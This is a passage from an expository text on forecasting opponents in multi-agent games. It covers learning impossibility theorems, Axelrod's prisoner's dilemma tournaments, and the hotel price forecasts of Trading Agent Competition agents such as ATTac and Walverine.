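Small forecasting errors do limited damage. Let V be the highest value of any bundle of goods and b the largest total that an agent might bid. If the forecasts misstate the distribution of prices by at most δ₁ at any point, and the probabilities of winning the various bundles by at most δ₂ in total, then no agent can gain more than

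ε = 4δ₁b + 2δ₂V

by changing its strategy. With V = 100, b = 150 and errors of one percent, ε is 8. This is a worst case, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

A forecaster who uses this method needs the rules, the distribution of preferences and a bidding strategy that all the agents share, but no past prices. A shared strategy is hard to achieve in a tournament of independent designers. Osepayshvili and colleagues found that agents gain little by abandoning the strategy once they all use it. With five agents and five slots, no agent could gain by switching to any of 52 alternatives. In 15 of 16 other settings, the best switch gained less than two percent. But agents that start with other strategies may never adopt this one, and until they do, the self-confirming prices can be wrong.

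### What learning cannot guarantee

Several theorems show that even ideal learners may not learn to predict one another, however long they play. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that agents will reach an equilibrium that can be computed in advance.

The simplest result applies to every forecasting method. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that for any rule that assigns probabilities to the next move, there is an opponent that does the opposite of what the rule predicts. In rock-paper-scissors, this opponent could run the same rule and play whichever move it rates least likely. The rule gives that move a probability of at most one third, but the opponent is certain to play it.

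A learner therefore has to restrict the strategies it considers. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that a player learns to predict its opponent if its initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. If both players meet this condition and play best replies, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar asked whether players could arrive at such beliefs without starting in equilibrium.

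His theorem concerns two players who know the payoffs and repeat a game forever, giving less weight to later rounds. Each has a set of "conventional" strategies, which the other should be able to learn to predict. The sets must be "neutral". Roughly, this means that they do not depend on the payoffs, treat both players and all moves alike, and do not shrink when a player has more moves. It also means that they include a non-random version of each of their random strategies and simple variants of every strategy, such as one that plays paper wherever the original plays rock. In rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs then allow a player both to learn to predict all the opponent's conventional strategies and to have a best reply among its own. The same is true of any game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does), provided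 the players are impatient enough.

For rock-paper-scissors, the proof starts with any non-random strategy in a player's set. By neutrality, the opponent's set includes a strategy that makes the same calculations and always plays the move that beats the player's. If the player could learn to predict that opponent, it would foresee losing every game and do something else, so the original strategy cannot be a best reply. If a random strategy were a best reply, its non-random versions would be too, so random strategies are also ruled out.

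For example, suppose each player believes that the other will always play rock, always play paper, always play scissors, or choose at random. The best reply is to watch the first moves and then play whatever beats them, but this strategy is not one of the four. If both players use it, each is doing something the other thought impossible. Adding this strategy to the list doesn't help, because the best reply to the longer list is even more complicated.

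Nachbar stresses that the theorem does not show that learning will fail, or even that it is likely to. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that to reach equilibrium, players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including some in which they want to coordinate.

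Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that players are unsure of each other's payoffs. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. Before the first game, they add a small random amount to each payoff, which then stays fixed. Each player knows its own payoffs but only the distribution of the other's. The players are perfectly rational, may discount the future at any rate, and learn only from observed moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero. Play also fails to approach equilibrium.

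The reason is easiest to see when players care only about the next game, since the proof for patient players is much longer. A player's forecast gives each of the player's moves an expected payoff. Because the payoffs are randomly perturbed, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so the player has one best move and plays it with certainty. An opponent that forecasts well expects that move and plays the one that beats it. But if the first player also forecasts well, it expects this reply and chooses a different move. No pair of moves is consistent with two good forecasts, so at least one player forecasts badly in every game.

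An outside observer may still see regular averages. When two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, the frequencies of their moves approach equilibrium in the long run, even though the moves follow patterns that neither player detects. An agent that needs to forecast an average hotel price is in some ways more like this observer than like a player guessing the next move, as long as its own bids have little effect on the other agents.

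Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, drop the assumption that players are rational. In an "uncoupled" learning process, each player can use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies to adjust its strategy, but not the other players' payoffs. Most ordinary learning methods are uncoupled. They prove that no uncoupled process with smooth, deterministic adjustment in continuous time converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games that each have only one equilibrium.

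In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, three players have two moves each, and each player wants to make a different move from the next player. At equilibrium everyone chooses each move half the time. If player 1 drifts to 55 percent while the others stay at 50, the players are at what would be the equilibrium if player 3's payoffs were slightly different. In that other game, player 1 would have to stay at 55 percent. Player 1 cannot take player 3's payoffs into account, so it must stay there in the actual game too, and its own adjustment does not bring it back to 50. The same is true of the other two players, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium is then unstable.

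The theorem still allows learning to lead to equilibrium in special classes of games, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two economists, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in non-random strategies with certainty, if one exists. Before assuming equilibrium, a forecaster therefore has to consider which game the agents are playing and how they learn, as well as how long they have had to learn.

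Learning that does not converge may be regular or chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two rock-paper-scissors players who gradually make a move more often when it does better than their average. When both players score zero for a tie, the frequencies of their moves circle the equilibrium in regular patterns without reaching it. When a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, some starting points lead to chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that one cannot tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

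In one chaotic case, with a tie worth a quarter of a win, small differences in the players' starting frequencies grew by about 4.9 percent per unit of the model's time. At that rate, an error in measuring those frequencies becomes ten times larger in about 47 units, so measuring them ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 47 units, however long it already was. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) recovered the learning rule for this game from a small amount of data, and simulations with the recovered rule showed almost the same overall pattern as the original. But knowing how the players learn does not remove the limit on forecasting, because two simulations with the same rule still separate if their starting points differ slightly.

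Sato and colleagues add that an opponent who can extrapolate a regular pattern will win more often. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium or in chaos.

Each player's average score over time is the same on these chaotic paths as in equilibrium, so the average can be predictable even when the next move is not. This does not hold for all chaotic learning. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a case in which the agents do worse on average than in equilibrium.

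More players make irregular behaviour more likely. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, find chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, without any payment for ties, when three learners play in a ring. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, find that in games with random payoffs and very many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. The travel game has eight players and a huge number of possible bids, but its payoffs are far from random, so this result is only a reason for caution.

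### Trusting a model as far as the data go

An agent that cannot be sure of predicting its opponents can still limit its losses when a prediction is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a way to do this in poker. The method computes a program's best strategy against an opponent who follows an estimated model with probability c and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the program most. With c = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with c = 1 it is a best reply to the model.

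In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is simple. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Confidence c in the model | Best strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
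| Above 8/9 | always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gives up a third of the possible gain and reduces the worst loss by two thirds. Johanson and colleagues report that in two-player Texas Hold'em, strategies of this kind were substantially more robust than best replies and still took advantage of the opponent's suspected tendencies.

A single value of c is a crude measure of confidence, because a poker program encounters some situations often and others hardly ever. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, let the confidence at each decision point depend on how often the program has observed the opponent there. Where it has no observations, it prepares for the worst. If, for illustration, c = n/(n + 10) after n observations, the rock-paper-scissors player begins to favour paper after 20 observations and plays only paper after 80. In tests on two-player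 limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, they found good trade-offs between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable, even with very little data.

The method combines a forecast from data with a calculation from the rules, and gives the data more weight as they accumulate. It was meant partly to limit losses when an opponent has changed its strategy, but a count of observations does not reveal such a change, so the method gives eighty games against last week's version of a program the same weight as eighty against today's.

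## Tournament records: when the past was a good guide and when it was not

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma. Entrants to the second knew the results of the first, so the two tournaments are an early record of how well success against one pool of opponents predicts success against the next.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player scores more on any single move by defecting, but over many moves the opponent can retaliate, and both may end up with 1 point a move instead of 3.

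### Axelrod's two tournaments

Game theorists submitted 14 programs to Axelrod's first tournament, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game. If both players always cooperated, each would score 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few moves.

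Axelrod then looked for programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in the same field, and found three. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample, but nobody entered it. Another was a revision of Leslie Downing's entry, which estimated how the opponent responded to its moves and chose accordingly. The original initially assumed that opponents would not respond, so it defected on its first two moves and provoked retaliation. With a more optimistic initial assumption, it would have won by a large margin.

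Axelrod sent this analysis to all 62 entrants in the second tournament, who could use its lessons when designing their programs (*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod, 1980). Anyone forecasting the second tournament from the first would have had good reason to back Tit for Tat or either of these two improvements.

| Program | Against the first field | In the second tournament, out of 63 |
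|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | won | 1st |
| Tit for Two Tats | would have won | 24th |
| Revised Downing | would have won by a large margin | 38th and 40th (two people entered it) |

Much of the damage to Tit for Two Tats came from a new program called Tester. Tester defects on the first move. If the opponent ever defects, Tester goes back to cooperating and plays Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise, it soon starts defecting on every other move. Since Tester never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a move. Tit for Tat retaliates on the second move and averages almost 3, a difference of 225 points a game.

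Axelrod found a formula that closely predicted a program's overall average from its results against five of the 63 entries, including Tester. Tit for Two Tats finished 27 points a game behind Tit for Tat, and by this formula its results against Tester account for about 16 of those points. Tester also exploited the revised Downing programs, which calculated that their best choice was to keep cooperating with an opponent that cooperated just over half the time.

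Axelrod's explanation is that some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be nice and forgiving, while others had learned that they might gain by exploiting such programs. The exploiters did not do well either. Tester came 46th, and Tranquilizer, which cooperates for a dozen moves or more before trying an occasional defection, came 27th. So a new program can make a forecast fail without doing well itself.

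The comparison does not isolate the effect of redesign. Most of the contestants were new, recruited through magazines for users of small computers, and the field was four times as large. Axelrod had also changed a rule, so that the length of a game was no longer known in advance. But Tit for Two Tats was the same program in both fields, and its losses to Tester were unrelated to the length of the game. Nobody could have predicted those losses by reweighting the first tournament's scores, because Tester had not played in it.

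### Selection without redesign

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if the 63 programs kept playing and nobody revised them. Each program started with an equal share of the pool. In every generation, he averaged each program's scores against all the programs, weighted by their current shares, and set its next share in proportion to its current share times this average. This is the same rule for updating shares as in the derivation of Price's equation, with the learning term set to zero.

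By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original numbers. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared. Tit for Tat led throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

Paul Harrington's program came eighth in the tournament, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It plays much like Tit for Tat until move 37, when it defects. After that it defects more and more often, unless the opponent retaliates at once. Its share of the pool grew for about two hundred generations, while it still had weak programs to exploit. As they disappeared, it began to decline, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

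A smaller pool shows how this happens. Suppose 60 percent of the programs are easy to exploit, 20 percent play Tit for Tat and 20 percent are exploiters. An exploiter averages 4 points a move against an easy program, 2 against Tit for Tat and 1 against another exploiter. Tit for Tat averages 2 points a move against an exploiter, and an easy program averages 1.5. In all other games, each side averages 3. The exploiters' share rises for eleven generations, to 30 percent, and then falls to nothing. They outscore Tit for Tat only while easy programs make up more than half the pool.

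Axelrod computed Harrington's whole rise and fall from one table of scores recorded before the first generation. A forecaster who fitted a trend to Harrington's first two hundred generations would have predicted further growth. When selection is the only source of change, old data can be a complete guide to the future if the forecaster has a score for every pairing and knows how shares change.

These conditions are easier to meet in a two-player game than in the travel game, where a complete table for the 2002 seeding round would need more than 75,000 entries, one for each possible line-up. The simulation also assumes that Harrington would have watched his program decline for hundreds of generations without changing it.

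### How far the winner depended on the field

Selection could also have changed the winner of the first tournament. Tit for Tat won largely because of its scores against two programs that finished below the top eight, Downing's and James Graaskamp's. It scored 597 against each. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, scored 601 against Downing's but only 310 against Graaskamp's, and the other six nice programs did badly against both. If Graaskamp's program is removed from the published table of scores, Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry wins.

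Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the same table to work out which programs would have won a tournament with an elimination round. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) They divided the 15 programs, including the random one, into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat reached the final 42 percent of the time, slightly more often than any other program. But it won only 11 percent of the tournaments, compared with 30 percent for Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry.

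When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs against one another, Tit for Tat tied for last, though all eight totals were within ten points of one another, out of more than 4,000. The programs' earlier scores were almost useless for predicting which of them would win, because the opponents that had made those scores differ had been eliminated.

In the second tournament, the rankings of the nice programs depended largely on how they coped with Tester and Tranquilizer, neither of which had played in the first. A forecast that Tit for Tat would win again was correct, even though its lead in the first tournament had come against different opponents.

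Tit for Tat's second victory was also partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Many of the programs make random choices, so the results vary. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate relative of it won about 31 percent. Danny Champion's program, second in 1980, came twelfth after they corrected a variable that could carry its value over from one match to the next. They do not know whether this fault affected the original result.

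Knight and colleagues then added programs from a modern collection of 209. Tit for Tat won 85 percent of the possible tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. With all 209 in the field, the best 1980 entry, Borufsen's, came 16th, and automated training had produced most of the programs above it. They conclude that the original field especially favoured Tit for Tat, since many entrants had designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it.

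Axelrod had also tested this dependence by recalculating the scores for six hypothetical tournaments. Five of these each gave five times the weight to one of his five representative programs and the part of the field it stood for. The sixth gave the same extra weight to the part that none of them represented. Tit for Tat won all but one of the six, and came second in the other to a program by Robert Leyland that had come 49th in the actual tournament. Together with the reruns, this suggests that Tit for Tat's success was robust to moderate changes in the mix of 1980 programs, but not to the arrival of many programs of new kinds.

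### ATTac from 2001 to 2003

In the Trading Agent Competition, ATTac's designers sometimes retrained its price predictor on new games and sometimes left it unchanged. The agent's results over three years are therefore evidence about how useful old data is, though less direct evidence than Axelrod's table of scores.

| Round | Price models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 final, 24 games | retrained during the final | second |
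| 2002 seeding, 440 games | 2001 models, frozen | first |
| 2002 semifinal, 14 games | retrained on 2002 games | sixth of eight, eliminated |
| 2003 competition | 2001 models | won |

After 16 games of the 2001 final, ATTac trailed the leader, livingagents, by an average of more than 250 points a game. Stone and colleagues report that the gap in the averages was down to 22 points before the last game. ATTac must therefore have outscored livingagents by about 500 points a game over the seven games in between. ATTac retrained its predictor on recent games throughout the final.

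The timing suggests that retraining helped, but other things were changing too. By the end of the final, the designers had adjusted a setting by hand so that ATTac would wait longer before buying flights. Another agent, whitebear, also narrowed its gap to livingagents, from more than 250 points after 16 games to 157 at the end, so livingagents may have had some worse games. Livingagents beat ATTac by 647 points in the last game and won the tournament by an average of 48 points per game.

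The two agents also had different clients, drawn at random. After the competition, the organisers used seeding games to estimate how much clients' preferences affected scores, and adjusted the results of the final accordingly. The adjustment put ATTac ahead of livingagents, the original winner, by 4,154 points to 4,094.

For the 2002 seeding round, ATTac's designers entered it with the models it had at the end of the 2001 competition and switched off learning. It finished first of 19 agents over 440 games, with a weighted score of 3,131, two points ahead of SouthamptonTAC. SouthamptonTAC led by 50 points on the unweighted average, and its designers had reportedly been experimenting in the later days of the round, which carried the most weight. Even so, models trained a year earlier had kept ATTac at or near the top.

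The designers then turned learning back on and retrained ATTac on the seeding games, and it was eliminated in the semifinal. They report that it came sixth, but the raw averages in Wellman and colleagues' price study put it fifth, 63 points below the last qualifying place. The following year the designers went back to the 2001 models, and ATTac won.

### Why ATTac failed in 2002

The obvious explanation is that the seeding games were a poor guide to the semifinal for ATTac, as we would expect from the argument about nonstationarity. Stone and his colleagues also considered bad luck, improvement in the other agents, and a software fault or shortage of computing power after a move to different computers.

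Luck is hard to rule out because a gap of 63 points a game adds up to less than 900 points over the whole semifinal, and ATTac had lost a single game, the last of the 2001 final, by 647 points.

There is good evidence that the rival agents improved. In *Trading Agents Competing*, Wellman and colleagues compared the value the agents' trades produced for clients, net of flight costs, with the most a central planner could have achieved. The agents reached 67 percent of this maximum in the 2002 qualifying round, 76 percent in the seeding round, 88 percent in the semifinals and 89 percent in the final. In 2001, the organisers kept a simple agent unchanged through the preliminary rounds, and its standing fell substantially as teams revised their agents.

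The dates of the 2002 rounds hint at how much of the improvement came from selection. The semifinals and the final took place on the same day, leaving little time for redesign. Half the agents were eliminated between them, yet efficiency rose by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Only three agents were eliminated between the seeding round and the semifinals, but the teams had sixteen days to work on their programs, and efficiency rose by 12 points. Redesign may therefore have mattered more. But those three were the lowest scorers in the seeding round, and at least one of them would have played in about five out of six games, so losing them could also have made a large difference.

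Wellman and his co-authors suspected that stronger opposition was part of the reason for ATTac's failure. Some of its semifinal opponents had improved a great deal. kavayaH, which took the last qualifying place, had a weighted average of 2,549 in the seeding round and averaged 3,200 in the semifinal, while ATTac's average hardly changed, from 3,131 to 3,137. But livingagents, essentially the same agent as in 2001, rose from 3,091 to 3,310, so an old strategy could evidently still do well against the improved field. Wellman and colleagues suggest that livingagents may have been a special case, because it benefits in some ways from playing with effective, adaptive agents. ATTac's victory in 2003 with its 2001 models also counts against the stronger-opposition explanation, unless the later field was weaker.

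That leaves the retrained models, which could have been bad because the 2002 data were unrepresentative or because something went wrong in training or running the predictor. The 2003 result fits both explanations, since going back to the 2001 models would have fixed either problem. The price study by Wellman and colleagues helps distinguish them. ATTac's 2001 predictor did well on the 2002 semifinals and final, so the data can explain the problem only if the 2002 seeding games were a worse guide than games from the year before. kavayaH, which also learned from past games, forecast the 2002 prices fairly well.

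On this evidence, Stone and colleagues came to think a fault was the most plausible explanation. It does seem the most likely one, but they inferred it from the results and did not identify an actual error. kavayaH is also an imperfect comparison. It used neural networks with inputs that its designers had chosen by experiment, so the same games could have misled ATTac's algorithm but not kavayaH's.

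ATTac's failure in 2002 is therefore poor evidence that old data mislead. Its 2001 models did well in two later competitions, which is better evidence that old data can remain useful. But those results also depended on ATTac's own methods for bidding and for deciding when to buy flights, which may have made up for forecasts that had become less accurate.

Stone and his co-authors call their competition results "anecdotal rather than scientifically conclusive" because there were so few games. More games would have reduced the effect of luck, but the agents would still have differed in many ways besides their forecasts. To measure the effect of retraining in 2002, the designers would have had to enter two copies of ATTac in the same semifinal, on the same computers, one with the 2001 models and one with the new ones, but the tournament had room for only one copy.

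## Hotel price forecasts scored on the same games

Forecasts are easier to compare than whole agents. Only eight agents can play in a game, but researchers can check any number of forecasts against its prices, including forecasts from agents that did not play. After the 2002 competition, Wellman and colleagues asked all 19 teams how their agents had predicted hotel prices and what they had predicted. Sixteen teams replied, and 13 of them had agents that relied on explicit forecasts.

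The comparison uses only opening forecasts, which an agent makes before any hotel auction has closed or produced a useful price, from the 28 semifinal games and the 32 games of the final. ATTac has two entries, its 2001 and 2002 predictors. Some of the forecasts are reconstructions. harami was eliminated in the seeding round and played in none of these games, and the designers of ATTac and Walverine worked out what their agents would have predicted in games they missed. kavayaH's designers had forecasts for only 45 games, so Wellman and his co-authors adjusted its averages for the difficulty of the other 15.

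### Averages of past games

Ten of the 13 agents based their forecasts on average prices. Most of these used a fixed set of games, usually from the seeding round, and did not update the average during the finals. cuhk used a ten-game moving average, which it updated with every game. UMBCTAC used the last 100 seeding games for the semifinals and the 14 games of its own semifinal group for the final.

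SouthamptonTAC switched between ready-made forecasts. Its designers, He and Jennings, had sorted the seeding games into competitive, semi-competitive and non-competitive, and had set a reference price for every hotel room in each category of game. To choose a forecast before a game, the agent averaged each of the eight hotel prices over the last ten games and took the highest average. Judging from experience, they chose ten games because that was enough to dilute one odd result but few enough for the agent to respond to a real change.

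The agent then picked the category that best fitted this highest average. The non-competitive category fitted perfectly below $50 and not at all above $120. The semi-competitive category fitted perfectly from $100 to $150 and not at all below $50 or above $200. The competitive category fitted perfectly above $200 and not at all below $150. The fit varied linearly between these points, so the agent changed category at about $79 and $175. For a middle night in the Towers, it forecast $150 in a semi-competitive game and $80 in a non-competitive one. It used the semi-competitive forecasts from the start of the semifinals until the last eight games of the final, then switched to the non-competitive ones.

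### Learning from flight prices

ATTac and kavayaH learned how hotel prices depend on facts about the current game. ATTac's predictor estimates a whole probability distribution for each closing price, by a method that Stone and colleagues developed for the competition:

1. For every minute of every past game and every room still on sale, record the flight prices, the current hotel prices and the time at which each hotel auction closed. Record also how much the room's price rose before its auction closed.
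2. Divide the range of these increases into 51 intervals, each with about the same number of past cases.
3. For each of the 50 dividing points, estimate the probability that the increase in the current game will reach it.
4. Subtract neighbouring probabilities to get the probability of each interval. If the chance of reaching $100 is 60 percent and the chance of reaching $120 is 45 percent, the chance of an increase between the two is 15 percent.

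The third step uses boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. Each rule checks a single condition, such as whether the inbound flight on day 2 costs more than $300, and adds one number to a score f if the condition is true and another if it is false. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 means 50 percent, 1 means 73 percent and 2 means 88 percent.

The algorithm adds 300 such rules, one at a time. Before choosing each rule, it weights every past case by the probability that the current score gives to the wrong answer. For example, if the score gives a 73 percent chance that the increase will reach $100, a past case gets a weight of 0.27 if the increase did reach $100 and 0.73 if it did not. The next rule therefore mostly corrects the worst mistakes of the earlier ones.

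The order in which the hotel auctions will close is unknown at the start, so ATTac draws orders at random and combines the forecasts for each order. The game is equivalent when the days run backwards, so ATTac can use one predictor for the first and last nights and another for the two middle nights. This doubles the number of examples for each predictor.

kavayaH used a separate neural network for each hotel and night. The inputs were yes-or-no facts about flights, such as whether the prices for flying in on day 1 and day 2 differed by more than $50. The output was one of a short list of prices that the designers had drawn up from past games.

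### How Walverine computed prices

Walverine's forecast came from a search for prices at which clients would want exactly the 16 rooms available in each auction. If x(p) is the number of rooms that clients want at price p, the search repeatedly applies the rule

p(t+1) = p(t) + a[x(p(t)) − 16]

where a sets the size of the adjustment. Economists call this procedure tatonnement, after Léon Walras, who proposed it in the 19th century. The price goes up when clients want too many rooms and down when they want too few.

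Suppose a single hotel auction has demand x(p) = 40 − 0.2p, and let a = 2. At a starting price of $50, clients want 30 rooms, 14 more than the 16 available, so the price rises by $28 to $78. They now want 24.4 rooms, and the price rises to $94.80, then $104.88, then $110.93. Each step closes 40 percent of the remaining gap to $120, where clients want exactly 16 rooms. With a = 5, the price would reach $120 in one step. With a = 10, it would alternate between $50 and $190 forever.

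The travel game has eight linked auctions. If the second night becomes more expensive, some clients shorten their trips and stop wanting the third night as well. The search may therefore not converge, and an equilibrium may not exist. (The example with two goods and two agents, which had no self-confirming prediction, has no competitive equilibrium either.) *Walverine* (Cheng, Leung and colleagues, 2003) dealt with this by making the steps smaller over time and stopping after 300 rounds. Most of the adjustment happened in the first 30, and the prices usually came close to balancing supply and demand.

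At each step, Walverine added the demand of its own eight clients to the expected demand of the other 56. There are ten possible pairs of preferred arrival and departure days, all equally likely, so on average 5.6 of the 56 clients have each pair. For each pair, Walverine found the best trip in the Towers and the best in the Shanties, given flight prices, room prices and the penalties for travelling on other days. Suppose the Shanties trip is worth $80 more before adding the client's premium for staying in the Towers. This premium is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150, so 30 percent would choose the Shanties and 70 percent the Towers. That adds about 1.7 rooms to demand in the Shanties and 3.9 in the Towers on each night of the respective trips.

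The result is the equilibrium price for average demand, which can differ from the average equilibrium price. In the one-auction example, suppose demand is equally likely to be 10 − 0.2p or 30 − 0.2p. Weak demand leaves rooms to spare and a price of zero, and strong demand gives a price of $70, so the average price is $35. But average demand is 20 − 0.2p, which gives a price of $20. Wellman and colleagues recognised that the average price might be the better forecast. They used the price for average demand because it needed far less computing, and they suspected that the difference would be small with 56 independent clients.

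Walverine's forecast still used some past data. To estimate what a client would gain from entertainment on trips of different lengths, its designers used average ticket prices from the 2001 final. Tickets for the middle days cost about $85 then, but about $74 in the 2002 final. As a result, Walverine undervalued a trip from day 2 to day 4 by about $18. Past games also influenced the choice of model, since the designers had first tried the idea on data from the 2001 final. They wrote that agents improve so much during a tournament that early games may be weak evidence of behaviour in the finals, and they saw their strategy's low dependence on such data as an advantage.

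### Two measures of accuracy

The first measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the eight hotel prices. A $50 error counts the same whether or not it would change any client's trip.

The second measure, which the 2004 study introduced, is the expected value of perfect prediction (EVPP). For one client, the value of perfect prediction is

VPP = (value of the best trip at actual prices) − (value, at actual prices, of the trip that looked best at forecast prices)

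where a trip's value is the client's utility minus the cost of flights and rooms. EVPP is the average of VPP over all the preferences a client might have. A lower figure is better, and zero means that a perfect forecast would not have improved the choice of trips.

The client in the earlier example wanted to stay in the Towers from day 1 to day 4 but could fly home on day 2 for a penalty of 200. SouthamptonTAC's semi-competitive forecast for the three nights was $100, $150 and $150. At those prices the last two nights cost more than the penalty, so the client should go home early. This was the right decision in the game where the three nights closed at $5, $238 and $155, so VPP is zero even though the forecast is $130 away from the actual prices. In the game where they closed at $7, $92 and $70, the client should have stayed, and VPP is 38. At the non-competitive forecast of $50, $80 and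 $80, the client should stay, which costs nothing in the cheap game but 193 in the expensive one.

An agent has eight clients, so lowering EVPP by 1 should add about 8 points to its score. Wellman and his co-authors tested this in three sets of games between versions of Walverine and found gains of 8.9 to 11.6 points. In the tournament itself, accuracy explained at most 12 percent of the variation in scores. whitebear and SouthamptonTAC, which used historical averages, came first and second in the final, and Walverine came fifth.

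### The rankings

Walverine and the 2001 version of ATTac made the best forecasts. The table gives the main comparisons, with p-values from paired tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

| Comparison | Euclidean distance | EVPP |
|---|---|---|
| Walverine and ATTac (2001) | Walverine ahead, p = 0.16 | ATTac ahead, p = 0.18 |
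| Walverine and each of the others | Walverine ahead, p ≤ 0.03 | Walverine ahead, p ≤ 0.03 |
| ATTac (2001) and each of the others | not clearly better than kavayaH, harami or cuhk | ATTac ahead, p ≤ 0.01 |
| Forecasters that significantly beat the best fixed forecast | Walverine | Walverine and ATTac (2001) |

The best fixed forecast in the last row is a benchmark that no agent could have used. Wellman and colleagues searched for the single set of eight prices that would have scored best if predicted in every one of these 60 games. Only a forecast that changes from game to game can beat it, so an agent that averaged past prices could at best match it, however well its data represented the finals.

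Sixty games were not enough to tell whether Walverine or ATTac was more accurate, so their tie does not mean they were equally accurate. The games also involved only three line-ups of agents, one in each semifinal group and one in the final. A p-value calculated from these games accounts for luck in the draw of clients and flight prices, but not for how the ranking might change with other opponents.

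### Flight prices as a confound

Only Walverine, ATTac and kavayaH used the current game's flight prices, and no other agent matched the best fixed forecast on Euclidean distance. Flight prices help because more clients travel on days when flights are cheap, which raises demand for rooms on the adjoining nights. ATTac and kavayaH learned this relation from past games, whereas Walverine derived it from the clients' preferences.

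Wellman and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating Walverine's forecasts without some of its inputs. For forecasts without flight prices, they set every flight to its average opening price of $325.

| Inputs to Walverine's forecast | EVPP |
|---|---|
| Flight prices and its own clients' preferences | 38.0 |
| Flight prices only | 38.6 |
| Its own clients' preferences only | 47.9 |
| Neither | 49.1 |

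Using flight prices in its forecasts lowered Walverine's EVPP by about 10 per client, or roughly 80 points a game for an agent with eight clients. Without them, Walverine no longer beat the best fixed forecast. Using knowledge of its own clients barely changed EVPP but made a small but significant difference to Euclidean distance.

Walverine's lead over the averaging agents is therefore poor evidence that forecasting from a model works better than forecasting from data. The averaging agents ignored flight prices, and fitting a simple relation between flight and hotel prices to the same past games could have improved their forecasts. A fair comparison needs both methods to have the same information, as ATTac (2001) and Walverine did when they both used flight prices and tied.

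The two methods can also be compared without flight prices. With neither input, Walverine's forecast is a fixed set of eight prices, like those of the six agents that predicted the same prices in all 60 games. The next table is based on the price lists that Wellman and colleagues published. Its last two columns give each forecast's Euclidean distance from the actual mean prices and from the fixed forecast that does best on Euclidean distance.

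| Fixed forecast | Average price, nights 1 and 4 | Average price, nights 2 and 3 | Distance from actual means | Distance from best fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harami | $37 | $87 | 123 | 38 |
| livingagents | $62 | $142 | 87 | 127 |
| PackaTAC | $58 | $142 | 89 | 122 |
| RoxyBot | $48 | $128 | 87 | 90 |
| sics | $69 | $129 | 62 | 108 |
| whitebear | $51 | $121 | 82 | 77 |
| Walverine with neither input | $51 | $95 | 90 | 31 |
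| Actual means | $88 | $115 | 0 | 116 |
| Actual medians | $34 | $72 | 142 | 37 |

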